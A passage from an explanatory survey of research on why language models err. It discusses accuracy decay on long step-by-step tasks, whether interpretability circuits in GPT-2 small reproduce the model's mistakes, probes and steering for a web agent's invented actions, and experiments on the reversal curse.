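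| Task | What length counts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | Items | 61 (4.2) | 66 (4.2) | 141 (1.8) |
| Repeatedly multiply by one number and add another | Steps | 102 (13.9) | 45 (2.8) | 132 (1.0) |
| Choose the numbers with the largest sum, with no two adjacent | Numbers in the list | 88 (11.1) | 51 (4.2) | 82 (13.6) |
| Tower of Hanoi | Moves | 62 (3.2) | 34 (3.4) | 115 (3.0) |
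| Ordinary addition | Digits in each number | 16 (1.5) | 16 (2.3) | Formula fails |
| Addition by a prescribed method | Digits in each number | 24 (3.5) | 32 (3.1) | 21 (0.6) |
| Binary addition | Digits in each number | 11 (9.5) | 15 (5.2) | 14 (8.1) |
| Multiply a number by 7,869 | Digits in that number | 7 (2.5) | 8 (5.5) | 11 (4.8) |

The formula fitted most of the 24 cases well, with some smaller deviations. For example, it overestimated how often Flash would reverse short lists correctly.

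For the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli gave the models a rule for finding each move and asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still dropped on long sequences and followed the formula. They see this as evidence against a collapse of reasoning, because the models only had to follow the rule. But Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving models an explicit algorithm did not help, and they counted this as a limitation of the models. The two groups partly disagree about whether following a rule hundreds of times without a mistake is a test of reasoning.

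The formula failed outright only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. To test this, they wrote a prompt that prescribed every step: split each number into digits, reverse the two lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, carry the tens and reverse the result. They avoided the word "addition" to make the model less likely to fall back on a method it had already learned. With this prompt, Pro's results fitted the formula.

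This supports their explanation, although they did not check directly which methods Pro had used. It also limits what the formula can explain. If a model's usual way of adding changes with the length of the numbers, noise in a single fixed procedure cannot fully account for its errors, and researchers would have to find out when the model uses each method. The partial rules in Llama 3 8B are somewhat similar, since they also do not form one general algorithm.

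### Does a good fit support the proposed cause?

Raju and Netrapalli attribute the errors to attention, which is part of the architecture, but they measured only accuracy and length. Their results therefore support the shape of the curve relating accuracy to length more strongly than they support attention as its cause.

The researchers report that a curve for independent errors, with the same chance of failure at every step, does not match the data well, which counts against one simple alternative. But a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many patterns in which accuracy stays high and then falls. For example, a model might make more errors per step on longer sums because its training text contains few of them. This explanation, based on training data, could produce a similar curve without any build-up of noise in attention. A harder test of the formula would be to fit r and q on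 short tasks only and then predict accuracy on longer ones.

The data also don't show how the errors combine. Raju and Netrapalli tried a version of the formula in which errors partly cancel out, so that their variance grows in proportion to c instead of c², and it fitted about as well. They preferred c² because it gave smaller values of q, which they found easier to interpret. For repeated multiplication and addition, for instance, q for Flash was 13.9 with c² and 53 with c, even though each answer lies between −9 and 9 and so there are at most 18 possible wrong answers.

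That interpretation of q works less well on other tasks. A binary digit has only one wrong alternative, but the fitted values of q for binary addition range from 5.2 to 9.5. When models choose numbers from a list, the answer contains only 1s and 2s, yet q for Pro is 13.6. The models' hidden reasoning may involve other tokens, which could raise q. But if so, nobody can predict q from the task, and its size is poor evidence for c².

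Raju and Netrapalli's best evidence for the role of attention comes from changing the prompt. If the model errs by attending to irrelevant digits, labelling each digit with its position should help it attend to the right ones. They asked Flash to rewrite the two numbers as polynomials, so that the 7 in 7,869 becomes the coefficient of x³, then multiply the polynomials and convert the result back to a number. The fitted value of r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, which moves the drop in accuracy from about 7 digits to about 16. Flash with this prompt did better than Pro with the ordinary one.

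The theory predicted this result correctly. However, unlike the ordinary prompt, the new prompt also broke the calculation into smaller steps and included two instructions to check the work carefully. Either change could have improved accuracy without affecting attention. Researchers could separate these effects by testing a prompt with the same steps and instructions but no position labels.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

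The explanations make different predictions about problems with the same number of digits. If number frequency or familiar fragments matter, a model should do better on the problems made from common numbers or steps. Noise in attention gives no obvious reason to expect this difference. Raju and Netrapalli's formula describes average accuracy over all inputs of a given length, so their tests would not reveal it.

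The formula implies that accuracy should be almost perfect when c is small. Llama 3 8B nevertheless makes mistakes on single calculations with numbers below 1,000, although it had to answer without reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli's models could work step by step. Nikankin and colleagues' partial rules may explain these single-step errors better than noise does. Noise may still explain why a model that is reliable at single steps fails after a hundred of them.

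The position of the first mistake can help show whether a model fails because irrelevant digits interfere or because ordinary errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose a model adds 50-digit numbers and 200-digit numbers. If each step has a fixed chance of failing, the model should do equally well on the first 50 steps of both problems. If irrelevant digits interfere, it should make more mistakes in the first 50 steps of the longer problem, because all the digits are in the prompt from the start. More early mistakes would not prove that attention is the cause, because long sums may also be less familiar from training.

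Testing the proposed cause directly requires access to the network, which researchers have for DeepSeek R1 because its weights are public. They could measure how much attention the model gives to irrelevant digits, and check whether this rises with problem length and is higher just before a mistake. They could then reduce the attention to those digits while leaving the prompt unchanged. If noise in attention causes the errors, this should restore correct answers on long problems. If it doesn't, the formula may still describe how accuracy falls with length, but the proposed cause is probably wrong.

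## How well circuits account for a model's errors

Nikankin and colleagues located their arithmetic circuit using only problems that Llama 3 8B got right, and they learned little from it about the problems the model got wrong. A circuit can reproduce a model's correct answers without containing whatever causes its mistakes. To find out whether it contains the cause, researchers have to run the circuit alone on inputs the full model gets wrong.

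### Naming the right person

One of the most studied circuits completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does it.

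GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head computes a query at the current position in the text, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and copies information to the current position, mostly from the positions whose keys match best. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, which work roughly as follows.

1. Several groups of heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
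2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence. There they change the queries of later heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score as the next word.

The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones.

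Wang and colleagues found these heads through causal interventions such as activation patching, then checked the circuit against three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the full model after researchers ablate the other heads. It is complete if it includes every head that matters, and minimal if it has no unnecessary heads. The results supported the account, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that gaps remained.

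Researchers often measure faithfulness with an average. Let m be the raw score of the right name minus the raw score of the repeated name, averaged over many sentences. Then

F = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m_empty is the value for a circuit with nothing in it. If F is 1, the circuit matches the model on average.

This average can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce any of the model's errors. Suppose a model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one in 99 sentences and 1 point below it in one sentence, so m_model is 3.95. A circuit matches the model on the 99 sentences but scores the right name 1 point above the wrong one in the remaining sentence, so m_circuit is 3.97. If m_empty is zero, F is 1.005, which is almost perfect even though the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's only error.

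### Scoring successes and errors separately

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared the circuit's answer with the model's answer on each input and calculated two scores:

A_ok = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is right)

A_err = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is wrong)

A circuit agrees with the model on an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. In the naming task, the model's answer was whichever of the two names it scored higher. By this measure, GPT-2 small was wrong on only 884 of 100,000 sentences, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of sentences but on none of its errors. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, probably because any next word other than the right name counted as an error there.

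Zhang and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and three circuits found by algorithms. ACDC tries removing the connections between components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning trains adjustable gates that switch connections off. All three algorithms aim to match the model's output probabilities, so they do not reward a circuit for being right where the model is wrong.

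The main results use mean ablation, which replaces each omitted output with its average over similar sentences with three different names. The four circuits gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Wang and colleagues' circuit had an F of 0.956 and reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

One possible reason for the gap is that many errors are close calls. If the model only slightly prefers the wrong name, even a small disturbance can reverse its choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer for which the model preferred its top option over the second by a similar margin. The table shows agreement before and after this matching, with mean ablation throughout. It includes a second task, in which a small four-layer transformer predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

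| Task and circuit | Size | Correct answers | Errors | Matched correct answers | Matched errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| Names, ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| Names, EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Names, Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |
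| Python, found by hand | 8 heads | 77.1% | 35.8% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| Python, EAP-IG | 500 connections | 65.6% | 69.4% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

Matching reduced the gap for the EAP-IG naming circuit from 57 to 40 percentage points, so close calls account for part of that gap. For the other three naming circuits, the gap fell by only about five points. Random noise cannot explain their low scores either. With two names to choose from, noise that favoured neither would leave a circuit agreeing with the model at least half the time. These circuits agreed with it only 11% to 15% of the time, which suggests that they consistently favour the right name, perhaps because ablation removed whatever caused the full model's errors.

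The Python task shows that a circuit can reproduce errors well. The EAP-IG circuit gave the model's exact wrong answer 69.4% of the time, although there were 14 possible answers. But it failed to reproduce about a third of the model's correct answers, so it is not a very accurate copy of the model overall.

The gap also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Resample ablation replaces the outputs of the omitted parts with their outputs on a single sentence, instead of with an average. With this method, Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%.

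Results for larger models were mixed. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Agreement was only 46.7% on correct answers with matched margins, so the circuit did no worse on errors than on equally close correct answers. For Gemma-2 2B on an easier set of questions, circuits with 5% to 20% of the connections still agreed with the model less often on errors than on matched correct answers, by 15 to 21 percentage points.

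### Can a search for circuits learn from more errors?

GPT-2 small makes so few errors on the naming task that a search algorithm might ignore them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving errors half the weight in ACDC's search. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. At the model's usual error rate, this change would gain about 245 matches on errors and lose about 7,600 on correct answers per 100,000 sentences.

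The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less well than correct answers. Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the ARC-Challenge questions used in the circuit search wrong, but a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors.

Some errors may come from a general bias in the output. In a circuit for another model, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, adding a fixed amount to each answer letter's score raised agreement on errors from 38.5% to 62.8%, and on correct answers from 59.3% to 70.3%. A preference for certain letters is observable, so for these errors it would be sensible to count the model's answers by letter before looking for missing components.

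Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small does the task, and an account of a skill can reasonably omit whatever interferes with it. But researchers cannot use the circuit to diagnose most of the model's mistakes, because the circuit does not make those mistakes when it runs alone.

### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues next tried to repair Wang and colleagues' circuit, which keeps each head at only one position in the sentence, such as the end or the second "John". They considered 3,574 additions, each a head at a particular position. They used gradients to pick promising candidates, then ran each candidate circuit on all the training sentences. To choose among the circuits, they gave higher scores for reproducing errors and lower scores for added size and for any drop of more than half a percentage point in agreement on correct answers.

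The final extension added 63 head–position pairs to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on correct answers. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers. On a further sample of 5,200 sentences, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers had meant to allow.

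Adding any 63 pairs brings the circuit closer to the full model, so the researchers also tried random extensions with the same structure. These reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. Raising the score of the repeated name by a fixed amount reproduced only 20%, with the same loss of correct answers. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the particular heads they chose. The chosen extension also raised error agreement under resample ablation, from 40.9% to 60.9%.

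The researchers then traced how the restored heads produced the 137 errors. One example begins "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", and the model wrongly continues with "Courtney". Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, here "bone". That information changes the signal from the S-inhibition heads, and the name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. Patching only the changed signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

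To test the role of the object, they replaced it with "snack" in the same sentences and recorded what the restored heads read from that word. They patched this information into the circuit while it processed the original sentences, and the circuit produced the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition signal held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so the object influences the answer largely, but not only, through that signal.

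A separate effect begins in the first layer, where five restored heads change how the network represents the correct name. The name movers' keys then change, which makes the correct name harder to retrieve. Patching in the changed keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Researchers could discover part of this without examining the network's internals. They could change the object in the input sentence and count the errors for each word, which would show whether "bone" makes errors more likely. Those counts would not reveal that the word acts through the heads that normally suppress the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of the object matters, or why GPT-2 small learned to be sensitive to it. Explaining why it learned this would require evidence about training.

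About a quarter of the errors in the test remain unexplained, and the causal tracing covers one circuit in one small model. Zhang and colleagues also describe reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. Agreement on a single input is weak evidence because, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains, a circuit can compute a very different function from the model and still give the same answer there. Good average scores can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same search method and found that the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on new inputs.

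### Web agents that click on missing buttons

The naming task suits circuit research because the sentences have a fixed form and the answer is one word. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies a much messier error. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page and an instruction to choose only from it.

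Of the 2,071 actions the model took over 300 tasks, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist, although it could have clicked "Shop". Many of its invented elements had names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find". In the later layers, the researchers could often read such a word from the model's internal activity before it wrote anything about the page element. At one layer this was commonly the Chinese word for "search", which suggests that the model had settled on a general idea of searching rather than on anything it had read on the page.

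They trained probes to predict whether the next action would be on the list. A probe using the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC that Zhou and colleagues used, so guessing would score 0.5.

A probe might only detect something that accompanies the error. Aghzal and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour by using steering, which means adding a multiple of a chosen direction to a network's internal activity while it runs. They got their best result with a different probe, at the point where the model starts to specify the page element. Steering along that probe's direction turned 85% of hallucinated actions into valid ones, but also turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinated ones.

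At these rates, steering every action would lower the share of hallucinations from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and steering would have introduced about half of those that remained. The published percentages are consistent with a test on only 41 hallucinated actions, of which steering corrected 35, so the true correction rate could be quite different. Steering at twice the best strength corrected none of the hallucinations and made 97% of the valid actions invalid. An action counts as valid if it is on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task. In practice, a developer could have a program check each action against the list and ask the model to try again if the action isn't there.

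Steering shows that this direction influences the error, much as changing the known-entity features altered whether a chat model declined to answer. It does not show how the network computes the direction. Aghzal and colleagues looked for the responsible components by strengthening attention heads and weakening feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The best combination corrected 8.9% of hallucinations but broke 2.4% of valid actions. When they instead amplified one feed-forward layer tenfold, the model produced invalid actions, but these were often garbled strings or unrelated names, unlike the model's natural mistakes.

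The computation may be spread over many components, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong interventions. Superposition could make the relevant features harder to isolate. The input also caused difficulties. Corrupting the action list greatly reduced the probability of "Search" but did not reveal what in the list mattered. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same element and could recover it from the record of its actions. The researchers could not easily create pairs of similar inputs for patching, because removing the valid action the model had chosen led to a hallucination in only 38% of cases, and by the next step the two runs were often on different pages.

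The steering direction's effect also depended on how the prompt presented the actions. When a numbered list replaced the original JSON format, the same direction corrected 58.1% of hallucinations instead of 85.4%. It broke 7.0% of valid actions in both formats. If the direction represented only "this element does not exist", it should have worked about equally well in both.

One simple explanation is that the model may have seen so many web pages with search boxes in its training data that it expects one everywhere. Aghzal and colleagues did not test this. A first step would be to check whether the elements the model invents are the ones most common in web text, and whether it invents fewer search boxes on kinds of sites that rarely have them.

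### When the right answer is in the network

Internal measurements are more informative when two different failures produce the same wrong answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tests models on prompts that first assign the value "apple" to one key and later "banana" to another. A long stretch of filler follows each assignment, and the prompt then asks for the value of the first key. In a harder version, the same key receives three values in turn, and the model has to give the first.

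The model could answer "banana" because information about "apple" never reached the end of the prompt. Alternatively, the information could have arrived, but "banana" still got a higher score. To distinguish these cases, the researchers trained a probe on the final layer's activity at the point where the model answers. They then tested it on errors in which the model chose the wrong word from about 50 candidates. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, with filler that repeats a competing word 12 times:

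| Task | Filler length in tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on wrong-word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First of three values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First of three values | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

In the most favourable setting, 64% of the model's errors were wrong-word errors, in which it chose the wrong candidate word. The probe recovered the right word in 74% of these, or just under half of all errors. In the other 36%, the model did not answer with any of the candidate words.

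This is a success for the mechanistic approach. The final layer's activity feeds directly into the step that scores each possible next word, so the information about "apple" was still present just before scoring, yet the model produced another word. Word counts in the training text and error rates by prompt length could not have shown this, because they would be the same if the information had been lost in earlier layers. The difference matters for repairs, because developers need to help the model carry the information forward if it is lost, but change how the model uses it if it arrives and another word still scores higher. The lower probe scores with longer filler suggest that both problems may occur.

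Karim and colleagues also patched activity from runs with random filler, where the model should succeed, into runs with the distracting filler. Patching some late attention layers partly restored the preference for the right word. They conclude that late feed-forward layers corrupt the answer, but the patching evidence is hard to interpret. In one Qwen model, replacing the last feed-forward layer's output with its output from the run with random filler weakened the preference for the right word. If that layer's output had caused the error, the replacement should have helped.

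The most effective repair, restating the correct value every 128 tokens, required no access to the network. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 two-key questions correctly without the restatements and 399 with them. This ties the error to an observable quantity, the distance between the value and the question. It is less informative about the mechanism, because each restatement also adds a copy of the answer. Karim and colleagues designed controls with irrelevant or wrong restatements but did not report the results. All these tasks are artificial, and the researchers leave open whether the same failure occurs when models answer questions about real documents.

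A probe can also find information that the rest of the network does not use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives an example from agents in a simple grid world. Editing a hidden representation that predicted how decisive an agent would be changed its preferred actions much less than editing the text of its reasoning did.

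*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found a similar gap in a medical setting. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The study reports this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions, but the two figures are not comparable, because an AUROC is not the share of hazards that a probe detects. The more practical result is that mechanistic methods could not correct the model's errors, even though the probe distinguished the cases almost perfectly.

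## Experiments that separate the effect of data from that of architecture

Probes and patches describe a network after training. To learn whether an error came from the data or from the architecture, researchers have to train several networks that differ in one respect and compare their errors.

Researchers can change the data and keep the architecture, as Kandpal and colleagues did when they deleted documents and retrained a model. If the error disappears, the architecture alone was not enough to cause it. If the error disappears when they instead change the architecture and keep the data, the data alone was not enough. An error that survives both changes may come from something that all the networks share, such as the training objective, which is the task that training rewards. For most language models, that task is predicting the next word.

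Researchers also need to repeat each run with other random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the starting weights and often the order of the data. Suppose five runs that differ only in their seeds have error rates between 20% and 60%. If a single run with a new architecture has an error rate of 30%, the new architecture may have made no difference.

Even with many seeds, these comparisons may fail to divide an error between data and architecture. Suppose researchers train two architectures on two datasets. One combination has an error rate of 90%, and the other three have 10%. Starting from the combination with 90%, changing either the data or the architecture alone removes 80 percentage points of error. The two effects add up to 160 points, more than the whole error, because the high error rate depends on the combination.

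### Similar stages in different architectures

Biderman and colleagues pointed out that language models first reflect the frequencies of single words, then of pairs and then of triples. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, in which Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 snapshots of language models taken at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on one of two text collections, the Pile or OpenWebText.

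To isolate the effect of architecture, they trained 18 small models themselves. Six were transformers, and the other twelve were split evenly between Mamba and RWKV, two designs that process text without a transformer's attention layers. For each of six seeds, they trained one model of each design, giving all three the same passages in the same order.

The researchers then recorded the probability that every snapshot gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences, none of which appeared in the training data. They compared these with n-gram probabilities, which come from counting sequences of n words. The 5-gram probability of a word is roughly how often it follows the previous four words in the training text, and the 1-gram probability is simply its frequency. When a sequence was missing from the text, they used a shorter one. They also measured how similar the word's meaning was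 to its context, and fitted the formula

log p(word) ≈ b₀ + b₁ · log p₁ + b₂ · log p₅ + b₃ · similarity

where p₁ and p₅ are the 1-gram and 5-gram probabilities. All the models went through the same three phases. First, b₁ rose sharply, so the models were mostly predicting common words. Then b₁ fell while b₂ rose. Finally, both levelled off. Among the 18 small models, the log-probabilities of any two had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards, even when their architectures differed.

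The formula explained the most variation in a model's log-probabilities, between 86% and 98%, early on, when the models relied most on word frequency and could do little else. The share later fell but stayed above half even for the largest models. These models also kept giving common words more probability than expected from the 5-gram counts. This resembles the frequency effects that McCoy and colleagues found, although some reliance on word frequency is sensible when a five-word sequence is too rare for its count to be reliable.

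Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may be the main cause of the phases. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because every model was trained with that objective. The comparison of datasets is also weaker than it looks, because the two collections seem to have similar word statistics. Using n-gram counts from the other collection made little difference to the results. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with at most 169 million parameters and about two billion tokens of training text. The study measured predictions only on ordinary sentences, so it does not show that the architectures make the same mistakes on unusual ones.

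### The reversal curse

Researchers have studied the reversal curse with many kinds of experiments. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in 30 facts, and always came after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also included other facts in both orders, to help the model learn that the order can change.

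When the question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model gave the correct name 96.7% of the time and the correct description 50.0% of the time. In the opposite order, it scored 0.1% or less and gave the correct name no more probability than a random name. Smaller models, other training settings and a much larger dataset produced the same pattern. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the problem concerned facts stored in a model's weights.

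Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This comparison is less convincing because the second set of questions used only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, and because nobody outside OpenAI could count how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal task by a relation and its inverse, such as "husband of" and "wife of", for which "A is B" is only shorthand. A model that does not infer "every person is a nurse" from "every nurse is a person" has made no error, because the second statement does not follow from the first.

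The simplest explanation is that training on a name followed by a description raises the probability of the description given the name, but does not directly raise the probability of the name given the description. If this is right, the order of the name and description in the training text should predict which questions the model can answer.

### Changing the text

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training models on ordinary text and on copies with the word order reversed. The most successful method reversed the sentence but kept each name intact, so "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would become "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise".

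On an artificial task with five-word names, reversing the word order of the training text while keeping names intact raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Reversing the order of all words, including those within names, gave only 2.0%. The results on real facts were much weaker: a model with 1.4 billion parameters named the celebrity from the parent 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation. Many of these facts may have been too rare for either model to learn well.

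*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also found that training on facts in both orders nearly removed the difference between forward and reverse questions. It concludes that the models were biased toward the order they had read and that they understood inverse relations. The result supports the first claim more directly than the second, because a model that reads a fact in both orders can memorise each version without inferring one from the other.

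Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, therefore left reversed facts out of the training data. They taught Llama-3.2-1B facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", then added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Across 100 invented couples, the model's accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about 0% to about 50%.

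Their explanation depends on inductive bias. In the one-layer transformer they analysed, training tends toward weights with a small nuclear norm. This is a measure of a matrix's size that favours matrices whose rows resemble each other. A simplified version with one couple shows why that matters. Let the columns stand for the name in the question (Alice, Bob) and the rows for the answer (Alice, Bob), and let x be the unknown association from Bob to Alice:

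| Training data | Row for the answer "Alice" | Row for the answer "Bob" | Nuclear norm | Smallest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | 0, x | 1, 0 | 1 + \|x\| | x = 0 |
| With identity sentences | 1, x | 1, 1 | √(3 + x² + 2\|1 − x\|) | x = 1 |

When the training data contains only the forward fact, the smallest matrix has no link from Bob back to Alice. Adding the identity sentences fills in two more entries, and the smallest matrix then has the missing link, x = 1. In this simplified version, Bob leads equally to "Alice" and "Bob". In the full proof, the relation word "wife" makes the link to "Alice" stronger, but the proof assumes that the network represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites.

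The real language model partly learned the shortcut of answering "Bob" to "The wife of Bob is?". Its accuracy ranged from nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers to about 10% when they were three tokens long. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, although the theory treats it as equivalent. The theory therefore explains why such a remedy is possible better than how well it works in a real model.

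### Changing the objective or the architecture

Another approach keeps the facts in one order but changes what the network has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported 0% accuracy on one reversal task for Llama and about 80% for GLM, which has a different training objective. The two models also differ in other ways, so better evidence comes from BICO, a new fine-tuning method that raised Llama's own accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

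*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined which part of a new training objective is responsible for its effect. In masked language modelling, a network predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. An ordinary next-word model can be trained in a similar way by showing it a sentence with some words hidden and having it write out the full sentence. On the invented celebrities, the first method scored 86.4% and the second 45.0%, while ordinary next-word training scored close to zero. The gap between the first two scores is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because they were tested on different models, BERT-Large and Gemma-3 4B.

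The researchers then stopped hiding the name A, so the network never had to predict it from B. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets they tested this way. This is strong evidence that the new objectives helped these models by training them to predict A from B. Reversed text provides the same kind of training, so the effect of changing the data is hard to separate from the effect of changing the objective.

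That practice is not always necessary, however. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard transformers on facts in which every person was a single symbol. They gave the models many facts in both directions, but held back the reverse of other facts for testing. The models ranked the right answer first or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so 1 is perfect). When the researchers replaced each symbol with a two-token name, accuracy was 0.0%, whatever the number of layers.

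Wang and Sun propose two reasons for the failure. First, a transformer may represent Tom Smith differently when it reads his name and when it is about to write it, so that it can't connect the two directions of a fact. Second, learning about one person may disturb what the network stores about another with a similar name. Suppose α and β are the activities of one layer for two names that appear in the same training step, and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the two people's representations. A step of size η then changes the first person's representation by

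−η(α · α)g₁ − η(α · β)g₂

Ideally, only the first term would be present. If α · α is 1 and α · β is 0.3, the first person's representation also receives 30% of a change meant for the second.

To test the first reason, they built a network that predicts an internal representation of the next person instead of the name. This changed the objective as well as the architecture. The network could reverse many facts, but it did worse as it gained layers and as more people shared a first or last name. With 20 people sharing each token, some deep versions scored almost zero. Adding a memory layer, which stores different names separately, helped considerably. The same layer didn't help a standard transformer, so testing it there or counting shared names alone would not have revealed the whole problem.

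These designs are far from a general solution. They require engineers to know in advance where the network represents each person. The memory layer also assumes that every name refers to a different thing, so it would have trouble with synonyms.

### What several remedies say about the cause

The remedies below are not directly comparable in size, because the tasks differ and the last row uses another measure.

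| What changed | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added reversed text | Artificial five-word names | 0% | 100% | Golovneva and colleagues |
| Added reversed text | Real celebrities and parents | 0.9% | 3.6% | Golovneva and colleagues |
| Added identity sentences | 100 invented couples | About 0% | About 50% | Ma and colleagues |
| Added practice at restoring hidden words | Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 45.0% | Coda-Forno and colleagues |
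| Replaced names with single symbols | Artificial facts | 0.0% | Mean reciprocal rank of 0.81–0.98 | Wang and Sun |

The reversal curse seems to occur only when the training text gives facts in one order, the objective rewards only the next word, and the network doesn't connect a person's two roles. Removing any one of these conditions would then prevent the error, which would explain why several different changes work. A successful remedy therefore doesn't identify the only cause. A developer choosing training text could reasonably attribute the error to the missing order, while an engineer comparing designs could attribute it to the architecture.

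Two remedies can also produce the same answers in different ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues studied networks that had learned to reverse facts and found that their internal activity on a fact was far from their activity on its reverse. A simple classifier also had trouble distinguishing the difference in activity between a fact and its reverse from the difference between that fact and certain others. The researchers conclude that the networks had probably stored each fact twice, once for each direction.

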